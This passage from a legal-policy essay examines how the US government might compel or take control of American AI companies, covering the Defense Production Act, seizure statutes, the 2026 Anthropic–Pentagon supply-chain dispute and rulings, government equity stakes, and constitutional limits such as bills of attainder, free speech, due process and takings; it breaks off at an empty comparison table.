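Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. He had once been on the other side: as attorney general in 1941, he defended President Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of a strike-bound aircraft plant. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers". He sorted presidential actions into three categories, which Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes:

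- Congress has authorized the action, and the President's power is at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and the President acts in a "zone of twilight" where the answer depends on the circumstances.
- The action goes against what Congress has said or implied, and the President's power is at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, and a presidential order to take over an AI company would probably belong there too. Congress has legislated on forced sales in detail, confined CFIUS to foreign persons, and let the seizure powers in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. The administration could reasonably argue that Congress has never considered an AI emergency, which would put the case in the second category, where the seriousness of the danger counts for more. But Truman's lawyers told the Court that a halt in steel production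 would endanger the nation in wartime, and they still lost. To be reasonably sure of winning, a President would need a statute.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The most obvious statute is the Defense Production Act, which also contains Section 721. Its first title lets the President require a company to fill defense orders before any others, require it to accept and perform a defense contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that officials regularly use the priority power, including for software. Courts have rarely tested the other two powers. The government used them to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

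A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for a product that a company already sells. It is much less clear that the Act can make a company supply something it does not sell. Rozenshtein considered this question for two demands that the Defense Department might make of Anthropic, whose contract for its AI model, Claude, forbade certain military uses.

First, officials could demand Claude without those restrictions. They would argue that this is the same model on different terms of sale, and that the Act lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of its product and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations help Anthropic a little, because by default they let a business reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks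 that neither side has an easy case, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

Officials could go further and demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safety limits, which looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court had recently used this reasoning against most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein also compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused to order this in one of those cases, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. A company might also claim that its training choices are a form of expression, which would raise a First Amendment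 question that no court has settled.

Neither demand would change who owned Anthropic. Officials could, on the broadest reading of the allocation power, direct most of an AI company's computing to defense work, leaving little for its other customers. Its shareholders would then in effect own a government contractor, but they would still elect the board. Nothing in the Act's first title lets a President dismiss a director or cancel a vote. However, a chief executive who refused an order would risk up to a year in prison, because the Act makes willful disobedience a crime.

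These powers are also temporary, unlike Section 721, which has no expiry date. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that Congress had most recently extended them through September 2026, so any order after that date depends on a further renewal.

### Taking possession of a plant

The other seizure statute that existed in 1952 is still in force. It began as part of the Selective Service Act of 1948 and is now 50 U.S.C. 3816. The government's authority to draft people ended in 1973, but this provision does not depend on a draft. It lets the President place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, or for the nuclear weapons program. If a company refuses the order or fails to fill it, the President can take immediate possession of its plant, mine or other facility and have a government agency run it. Refusal can also bring up to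 three years in prison.

This power is the closest thing in current law to a presidential takeover of an American company, and *Youngstown* would not prevent its use if the President met the statute's conditions. But the statute suits a munitions factory better than an AI company. A copy of a model might count as an article, while access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. AI companies also rent much of their computing from cloud providers, so the most important facility may belong to someone else. Officials who occupied a company's offices would still need its engineers, who could resign.

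The owner also remains the owner. The government must pay fair compensation for what the plant supplies and rent for the plant itself.

A government takeover of a company can change little in the long run. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he refused to cooperate with a government takeover during a labor dispute. The government gave the business back, seized much of it again that December and returned it for good in 1945, and Avery ran the company until 1955.

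### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President more measures, but against fewer targets. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President can then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, which means that nobody may sell it, use it or exercise rights over it without a license.

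The government could base an argument on the Gulf investors that own parts of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Act covers "any interest", so an order could freeze their shares if the other conditions were met. Freezing a founder's shares would be harder, because a fund that owns some of a company's shares has no interest in shares that belong to somebody else. Officials might instead try to freeze the company's own assets, on the theory that every shareholder has an interest in them. Courts would probably be wary of that theory. They have already held that President Trump exceeded the Act with his 2020 prohibitions on TikTok and with his tariffs.

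Blocking does not transfer ownership of the frozen shares either. The Act contains one power to transfer title, known as vesting, which Congress added in 2001. It applies only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The President may then confiscate the property of foreign persons, organizations or countries that the President determines took part.

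The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gives the President somewhat broader power in a declared war. In 1942 the government used it to take nearly all the shares of General Aniline & Film, an American chemical and film company with ties to the German group IG Farben, and sold them in 1965. This was a forced transfer of an American company, but its legal basis was enemy ownership.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

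In 2026 the government threatened or used several of its powers against Anthropic, an American AI company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

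That fall, the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

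On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Rozenshtein noted the next day that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its technology as essential.

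Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his ban would have cut the company off from Amazon and Google, which own shares in it, supply much of its computing power and sell to the Pentagon.

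The formal designations followed on March 3. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that Hegseth relied on two statutes, a 2010 law covering the military's national-security systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that the company had been acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4 Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here," in an email about the latest draft contract.

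The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. An order under the Act would have let Anthropic ask a court how far the power extends, and it would have undercut the claim that the department could not safely rely on Claude.

### Opposite rulings in San Francisco and Washington

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each statute. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions later that month. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, holding that officials had retaliated against the company for protected speech and denied it a fair procedure.

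Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. Undisputed evidence showed that once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. The earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act weakened the government's case because it implied that Hegseth considered the company essential. The government's interest in working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, weeks after the designation also weakened its case. The statute also did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company. However, Lin rejected a separate separation-of-powers claim, and neither side disputed that the department could choose another AI supplier.

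Some supporters of the designation thought Lin had missed the practical problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to tell every military contractor to avoid the company.

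The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the 2018 statute, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

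Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation on September 25. They found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and that the majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

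The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The 2010 statute refers to an adversary, while the 2018 statute refers to a risk from "any person", which fits an American supplier more easily. The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and the difference in wording doesn't explain that disagreement.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

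For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 statute, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors. The department has already largely moved away from Anthropic. In September, officials expected to shift all classified AI work off the company's systems by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

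Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But officials wanted different contract terms, and there is no record that they demanded Amodei's resignation or the founders' shares. The founders kept their jobs and control shares. The Washington ruling still matters to other founders because it lets the government treat an American company as a security risk over limits its leaders placed on their own product, even when no foreign owner is involved.

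### Stakes and golden shares

The government has had more success gaining ownership by bargaining. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that by November 2026 the government held stakes in 40 companies, mostly in industries it considers strategic. Klaassen calls these deals bids for control and contrasts them with earlier bailouts, which were meant to be temporary.

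The series began with the chipmaker Intel. In early August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump a few days later. On August 22, Intel agreed to give the government 433 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.9 billion. Much of that money came from grants the government had promised Intel but not yet paid.

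The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder but gave it little direct control, and Tan kept his job. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters.

The golden share in U.S. Steel, by contrast, gives the government a good deal of control but no claim on profits. It lets the President veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, changing the company's name or sending production abroad. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the administration objected. The government got this share because Nippon Steel needed its approval, and it would have no such leverage over an American founder without a foreign buyer or investor.

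By mid-2026, President Trump was discussing public stakes in AI companies. If these resembled the government's stake in Intel, they would not end a founder's control. For example, a founder who owns 13 percent of a company has about 60 percent of the votes if the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the company issued enough one-vote shares to give the government a tenth of the enlarged company, the founder would still have about 57 percent of the votes. Anthropic's founders would lose none of their Class F votes. To take control, the government would have to negotiate for special rights or for the founders' high-vote shares.

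Export controls could give the government bargaining power. In October 2026 Emil Michael, by then also a member of the President's AI task force, vowed to use these and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls apply regardless of who owns a company. A rule from January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply, but an AI company could lose many of its foreign customers under a similar rule.

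Such a threat is more credible because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. The government has also bargained over licenses before. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make them.

### Whether consent under pressure is voluntary

These agreements are voluntary in the sense that each company could have said no. Contract law makes it hard to undo a deal because of duress, since the company would have to show an improper threat and the lack of any reasonable alternative. Intel received the money and escaped some of the conditions attached to the grants. But it was negotiating with a President who had just called for its chief executive to resign, and who could cause it trouble in many other ways.

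Anthropic's experience shows that a company can refuse, and how much it can lose by doing so. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change a company's behavior. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. If the Washington ruling stands, the next company to receive such a demand will have more reason to agree.

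Courts looked more closely at this kind of consent after the financial crisis. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion, and AIG's board agreed to give the government almost 80 percent of the company. Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG for decades, sued through a company that was one of its largest shareholders. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the shares, and that the board's agreement did not make the demand legal. He awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders.

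None of the prominent deals since 2025 has removed a founder, though the founders of Intel and U.S. Steel were already long gone. But the government has forced out chief executives through bargaining. It replaced AIG's in 2008, and in March 2009 the Obama administration made Rick Wagoner leave General Motors as a condition of further aid. Both companies were close to collapse, whereas a successful AI company could more easily refuse.

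A founder's protection also depends on who elects the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so Meta's directors could not remove him for long without his consent. Amodei has less protection because Anthropic's trust elects most of its directors. Under enough pressure, those directors could appoint a new chief executive even if Amodei and the other founders kept all their shares.

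## What the Constitution protects when the owner is American

Government pressure on a company's directors or customers does not force the founder to sell shares. Suppose Congress goes further and passes a law that forces one founder to sell. Ruth Keller, an imaginary American citizen with no foreign partners, founded an AI company and owns a tenth of its stock. Her shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so she has about 53 percent of the votes. In the Keller law, Congress names her, declares her control of the company a threat to national security, and gives her 270 days to sell her high-vote shares.

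Congress could also remove her by barring anyone from holding more than 20 percent of the votes in any company that trains the most powerful AI models. Anyone over the limit would have 270 days to sell.

The narrow and broad views of forced divestiture diverge here. Section 721 simply omits American owners, so if a new statute covered them, the narrow view would hold only if the Constitution protected them. The Constitution protects Keller fairly well against a law that names her, but much less against the voting cap.

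### Bills of attainder

A bill of attainder is a law that punishes a named or easily identified person without a trial. From the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, the English Parliament used such laws to sentence suspected rebels to death, and milder versions to banish people or take away their right to vote. All thirteen American states passed similar laws against supporters of the king during the Revolution. The framers of the Constitution then banned bills of attainder unanimously and without debate. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court described the ban as a safeguard against "trial by legislature". Legislators can be swayed by popular anger, and they can vote on a person's fate after hearing only fragments of the evidence.

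The ban applies to legislation, so Keller could not use it against an order from the President alone. To use it against the Keller law, she would have to show that Congress had singled her out and punished her. Singling out is easy to show when the law names her. Congress could not avoid the ban by describing her instead of naming her, because the ban also protects the "easily ascertainable members of a group".

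Punishment is harder to prove, and Congress may sometimes legislate about one person. In 1974 it passed a law to take custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes, after he had signed an agreement providing for the destruction of some of them. Nixon objected that the law treated him differently from every other president. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court said he was "a legitimate class of one", because the papers of presidents from Hoover to Johnson were already in libraries and only his needed immediate attention. In a later case about the assets of Iran's central bank, the Court called the assumption that laws must apply generally "flawed", according to *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality*.

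Courts use three tests to decide whether a law punishes:

- The historical test compares the burden with those that legislatures have traditionally imposed as punishment, such as death, prison, banishment, confiscation of property and exclusion from an occupation.
- The functional test asks whether the law, given the type and severity of the burden, reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment.
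- The motivational test looks for an intent to punish in the legislative record.

### Why TikTok's claim failed

TikTok argued that Congress had confiscated its property and barred it from its chosen business. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). It found no confiscation because ByteDance could sell TikTok. The judges also thought the law was closer to a line-of-business restriction than to a ban on someone's profession. Line-of-business restrictions stop a company from engaging in certain activities or combining them, and courts do not regard them as punishment. The judges relied on two 1998 cases in which the telephone company BellSouth had challenged limits that Congress placed on it and other regional telephone companies by name.

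TikTok could also return to the American market at any time by completing a qualified divestiture. The judges held that a restriction a company can escape at any time is not punishment in the historical sense.

TikTok's case was even weaker under the other two tests. Under the functional test, a burden heavier than necessary counts as punishment only if it is so disproportionate that the government's stated purpose is not believable. The judges had already found that the law satisfied the First Amendment, and they considered it conventional to respond to a security risk by removing it. Under the motivational test, TikTok needed unmistakable evidence that Congress meant to punish it, and a few hostile remarks by legislators would not have been enough.

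Some of this reasoning would count against Keller too, since she would keep the sale price and could go on working in AI. But the argument about a way back applies poorly to her. After a sale, the TikTok app could return to the market, but not with ByteDance as its controlling owner. Keller is the owner, so she would have no way back after selling her control. Even a law that offers a way to avoid the penalty can be an attainder. *Brown* notes that some early attainders let people escape the penalty by swearing allegiance to the new government.

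### Why a person has a stronger claim than a company

The D.C. Circuit has assumed, without deciding, that the attainder ban protects corporations, while stressing how much they differ from people. In 2017, federal officials ordered agencies to remove the software of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company, because Russia might exploit its access to government computers. Congress then passed a broader ban. Judge David Tatel (2018), rejecting Kaspersky's attainder claim, called Congress's ban "prophylactic, not punitive" and noted that the company could still sell to other customers, Courthouse News reported. His opinion contrasted corporations with "living, breathing human beings", a phrase the judges in TikTok's case repeated. A company can lose one line of business and carry on with others, while a person barred from a profession may have no other way to earn a living. Tatel left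 open the possibility that Congress could brand a corporation as disloyal so severely that the branding amounted to punishment.

The Heritage Foundation describes *United States v. Lovett* as the Supreme Court's leading authority on the federal ban on bills of attainder. In February 1943, Representative Martin Dies attacked 39 federal employees as radicals with ties to communist front organizations and urged Congress to stop paying them. A House subcommittee questioned the accused in secret, without their lawyers. It wrote its own definition of "subversive activity" and found that Robert Morss Lovett, Goodwin Watson and William Dodd Jr. met it. The House then added a clause cutting off the three men's pay to a wartime spending bill. The Senate once voted 69 to 0 against the clause, but gave way because the House would not pass the bill without it. President Roosevelt signed the bill to avoid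 delaying the war effort, but called the clause unconstitutional.

The agencies kept the men at work, and the men sued for their wages. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the clause as a permanent ban on government work and struck it down. It held that exclusion from a chosen vocation is a severe punishment, even when a law mentions only pay. Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by one colleague, agreed that the men should be paid but thought the clause was not an attainder, because Congress had not specified an offense or declared anyone guilty.

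If the Keller law also barred her from running or advising any AI company, it would look very much like the law in *Lovett*. Without such a ban, she would lose control of one company but keep her career. Her lawyers would answer that she might soon lose her job as chief executive too, since the new controlling owner could replace the board. That argument is reasonable, but other companies would still be free to hire her.

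The government would argue that the law was preventive and did not punish Keller. It made this argument in the case of Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman who had been an open Communist for more than 25 years. A 1959 law made it a crime for a Communist Party member to serve on a union's executive board. The law was meant to prevent illegal or political strikes, and a jury convicted Brown although nobody had accused him of proposing one. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that prevention can be punishment too, since one reason for imprisoning people is to stop them from doing further harm.

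*Nixon* later limited this point. A person still has to show that Congress acted on a judgment of blame. Nixon could not show this, because the committee reports did not condemn his behavior and Congress wanted the papers for criminal trials and historians. The law also promised him just compensation for anything that turned out to be his property.

Congress would find it hard to write a law about Keller without blaming her. It could justify TikTok's sale by pointing to China's power over Chinese companies, whatever it thought of ByteDance's managers, but Keller answers to no foreign state. To explain why she had to sell when other founders with similar control did not, Congress would probably have to cite her conduct, opinions or character, which a court would look for as signs of punishment. Congress would have a better case if the difference lay in her company, for instance if it had the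 only model that could break into most of the world's computer systems. Keller might then be a legitimate class of one.

Congress still passes laws that fail this test. In 2003, the D.C. Circuit struck down a law that restricted the visiting rights of Eric Foretich, whose former wife had accused him of abusing their daughter. The court held that Congress had in effect declared him guilty. According to the Federalist Society's *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that attainders had generally targeted people who had once held political power. A famous founder who had fallen out with Washington would be a fairly similar target.

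### Why the voting cap would survive

*Brown* allows Congress to keep dangerous people out of sensitive positions if it uses general rules. The Court gave the example of a section of the Banking Act of 1933 that barred partners and employees of firms that mainly sell securities from serving as directors of certain banks. Congress had made no judgment about particular people, but had reasoned that anyone in both positions would be tempted to push the firm's securities on the bank and its customers. The voting cap rests on similar reasoning, that anyone with sole control of an extremely powerful technology might misuse it.

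Four justices dissented because they saw no difference between the two laws. Justice Byron White argued that both relied on what members of a group would probably do, since some underwriters are honest and some Communists would never call a political strike. The majority answered that party membership was only a rough sign of the danger Congress feared, while the banking rule described the conflict of interest itself. The voting cap is permissible under this distinction because it applies to concentrated control, which is the danger Congress would be worried about.

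The cap might apply to only three or four people when Congress passed it, but that alone would not make it an attainder. In *Nixon*, the Court cited with approval its earlier decision upholding the transfer of property from eight railroads to a new corporation that the government had organized. New founders could also come under the cap later, and those already under it could get out by giving up votes. But if Congress chose a threshold that only Keller's company met, and wrote an exception for each of her rivals, a court could reasonably treat the cap as a law about her.

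Congress could also define a risk in general terms and let officials decide, after a hearing, which owners meet the definition. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a law like this, which required organizations controlled by the world communist movement to register. A government board had applied the definition to the Communist Party after a full hearing, and the courts could review its findings. A similar law for AI companies could eventually apply to Keller alone without being a bill of attainder, because officials, rather than Congress, would have judged her.

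### Equal treatment

Keller could also argue that the law denied her equal protection. When TikTok made this claim, the D.C. Circuit asked whether treating the company differently furthered an appropriate government interest. The judges found that it did, because the government had identified security risks specific to TikTok and needed to deal with them quickly. They added that TikTok had received more individual attention than a company would get under the law's general route.

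TikTok relied mainly on a 1988 ruling about the media owner Rupert Murdoch, who had become an American citizen three years earlier. Federal rules forbade owning a newspaper and a television station in the same city, but Murdoch had temporary waivers in New York and Boston. Congress prohibited regulators from extending existing waivers, and his were the only ones. The D.C. Circuit struck down the prohibition, finding that it targeted Murdoch "with the precision of a laser beam" and that the reasons for it hardly explained why he was treated differently.

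This precedent would help Keller more than it helped TikTok. She could point to other founders with as many votes and similar models whom Congress had left alone. A court would accept almost any rational reason for singling her out if it regarded the Keller law as ordinary economic regulation. It would require a stronger reason if her company counted as a publisher or broadcaster, because the D.C. Circuit looks more closely at laws that burden a single speaker. The voting cap would easily pass either test, since it treats every owner above the limit alike.

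### Free speech without a foreign owner

The D.C. Circuit held that the First Amendment applied to the TikTok law because choosing and arranging videos is a form of speech. The government had compared the law to the closing of a bookstore where prostitution took place, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1986 without First Amendment review. The judges rejected the comparison because the bookstore had violated a general public-health law, while Congress had singled out TikTok.

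Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan reached the same result, but he thought intermediate scrutiny was correct, while the other two judges assumed that strict scrutiny applied. Foreign control was central to his reasoning. Congress had limited foreign control of mass communication since the Radio Act of 1912, which reserved radio licenses for American citizens and companies. A 1927 law refused licenses to any company with a foreign director or with a fifth of its stock in foreign hands. More recently, regulators had revoked a Chinese-controlled company's authorization to operate transmission lines in the United States. If ByteDance or the Chinese government adjusted what Americans saw, it would do so from abroad, where foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights.

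Srinivasan, like the Supreme Court after him, considered the worry about personal data unrelated to anyone's message. He thought the worry about secret manipulation also bore little resemblance to censorship, because it applied to any content China might promote, even anti-Chinese posts if they served its plans.

Most of this reasoning does not apply when the owner is American. Keller and her company both have First Amendment rights. Congress has no comparable tradition of keeping Americans out of mass communication, though regulators have limited how much of it one owner may control. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld rules on owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station, which required owners in 16 especially concentrated local markets to sell one or the other. That precedent would help the government defend the voting cap, but the Court relied partly on the shortage of broadcast frequencies,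 which AI companies do not need.

The data argument would be weaker too. Srinivasan acknowledged that any business collecting vast amounts of data could pose that sort of risk. But if no foreign adversary could get hold of the data, Congress would have to explain why it was forcing a sale rather than imposing stricter privacy rules.

The argument about manipulation could even count against the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms remove or rank posts. It wrote that a state may not interfere with private platforms to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. If Congress removed Keller because her chatbot seemed to favor one party, it would be doing much the same thing. It would be safer for Congress to rely on dangers that do not depend on anyone's opinions, such as the ability of her company's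 models to help an attacker break into computers or make a weapon.

### Whether an AI model's output is expression

Courts have not settled whether running an AI model counts as expression. The platforms in *Moody* followed their own written guidelines when deciding which of their users' posts to show or remove. The Court did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment would still apply if a platform let an AI system decide which posts were hateful, because a person might no longer be making the choice.

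Keller's company has a decent argument that its models are expressive. It writes rules for how they should answer and trains them to follow those rules, which resembles an editorial policy. But nobody at the company chooses the individual answers, and much of what the models produce, such as computer code for a customer, is not the company's message in any ordinary sense.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that it was, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule. The case is a weak guide to a forced sale because the boy's mother was seeking damages for harm to one user.

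Even if a court decided the output was speech, Keller might not be able to stop the voting cap. In TikTok's case, the Supreme Court was unsure whether a rule about corporate control regulates speech, and her company could publish the same answers after the sale as before. The D.C. Circuit thought a sale would interfere less with speech than the agreement TikTok had proposed, which would have involved officials in the platform's daily operations.

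Keller would have a separate claim if Congress had acted because she criticized the government. In San Francisco, Anthropic won on such a claim against federal officials, though it lost in Washington. Her claim against Congress would be harder to win, because courts rarely strike down an otherwise valid law over legislators' motives. This is another reason the attainder ban matters to her, since motive is one of its three tests.

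### The right to a hearing

The best precedent on procedure is the 2014 case brought by Ralls, the company that President Obama ordered to give up its Oregon wind farms. A trial judge had ruled that Ralls had no protected property because it bought the projects without first seeking CFIUS review, knowing that the President might undo the purchase. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that Ralls gained full property rights when the purchase closed and that the government could not take them away without due process. The government must give an owner in this position notice of its action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence.

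Ralls, which put its losses at about $6 million, had met officials and sent them material during the review. Ropes & Gray explains that the court found this insufficient because Ralls never learned which concerns to answer. The court decided how much procedure was necessary by weighing the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in security. It let the government keep classified evidence secret and said a fair procedure before CFIUS would be enough, so the President does not have to hold another.

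The appeals court sent the case back with instructions to give Ralls the evidence and a chance to respond, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). Ralls then settled with the government on undisclosed terms and agreed to dispose of the projects, so no court ruled on whether the security concern was justified. Takiguchi, in *Economic Security as National Security*, reports that CFIUS now sends owners a "Ralls letter" with an unclassified summary of the risks, typically a few days before it acts. He thinks this protects owners too little and wants Congress to let courts set aside a President's decision when the President exceeds or abuses the power.

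Keller has owned her shares for years, so she would have at least as strong a right to a hearing as Ralls had if officials ordered her to sell. The hearing might not help her much, because a few days is very little time to answer the case for taking away her control of a huge company, and the most important evidence might be classified. But even a fair hearing would not make the order lawful if officials lacked the legal authority to issue it, as President Truman did in the steel case.

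If Congress itself ordered the sale, the *Ralls* ruling would help her even less, because people normally have no right to an individual hearing before Congress passes a law, even one that causes them large losses. With a general law like the voting cap, they have to rely on elections and lobbying. Those are unlikely to protect a person whom Congress names, and the ban on bills of attainder partly makes up for the missing hearing.

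### When a forced sale requires compensation

A forced sale at market price differs from a confiscation because a private buyer gets the property and pays the owner for it. The government usually owes no compensation because it has acquired nothing and the owner has received the property's value in cash. If the Keller law instead transferred any unsold shares to the Treasury, the transfer would be a taking and the government would have to pay for them.

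An owner can sometimes demand payment even when the government acquires nothing. According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), courts treat a regulation as a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of property. If some value remains, they consider how much the owner lost, whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembles a compulsory purchase.

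TikTok claimed a total loss, saying that a sale was impractical because China would not let it export the recommendation engine. The D.C. Circuit replied that this obstacle came from China, and that TikTok could still sell its other code, its brand and its large user base. No foreign government would block a sale by Keller, so if Congress excluded almost every possible buyer or set a deadline that nobody could meet, she could blame Congress for the loss in a way that TikTok could not.

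Suppose her company has a market value of $200 billion. Her 10% stake is worth $20 billion at that valuation, but a buyer who wanted control might pay $24 billion if the shares kept their extra votes. Under the Keller law she could sell the whole stake to one buyer. If the deadline forced her to accept 10% less, she would receive $21.6 billion, a loss of $2.4 billion. Under the voting cap nobody could buy control, so she would receive $20 billion at most, a loss of at least $4 billion. The voting cap, a general law, would cost her more even though the government could defend it more easily.

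Neither loss alone would come close to requiring compensation. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by about 75 percent or more, even though the owner was not paid. On expectations, Keller could argue that no law limited votes in AI companies when she founded hers, and the government could respond that Congress has often changed the rules for powerful industries. The voting cap would look like ordinary regulation, much as the rules for utility holding companies did in *North American Co. v. SEC*. The Keller law is more vulnerable to a takings claim because it makes one person bear the whole burden of a public benefit, which the Supreme Court has said the takings clause exists partly to prevent.

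The problem is harder if founders hold their power through a single share that carries votes but no claim to profits, because the voting cap could leave that share worthless. A court would have to decide whether to consider it alone, as a total loss, or together with the founders' valuable ordinary shares. The rule on total losses may also apply only to land. Musser describes a case about secret tobacco formulas in which two judges agreed to strike down a disclosure law but disagreed on this point.

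Even if Keller won, she would probably get money but still lose the company, because courts seldom block a taking when the owner can claim payment afterwards. Musser contrasts the tobacco law, which had no procedure for compensation, with a pesticide law that sent disputes over trade secrets to arbitration and survived Supreme Court review. A careful Congress would include such a procedure in the Keller law. The procedure would also weaken her attainder claim, as the promise of payment weakened Nixon's. In an emergency, the government might not have to pay at all. Courts have rarely had to test these arguments on security sales, and Takiguchi notes that they have not ruled on a takings claim in a CFIUS case.

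### How the two laws compare

| Test | Law that names Keller | Voting cap for every owner |
|---|---|---|
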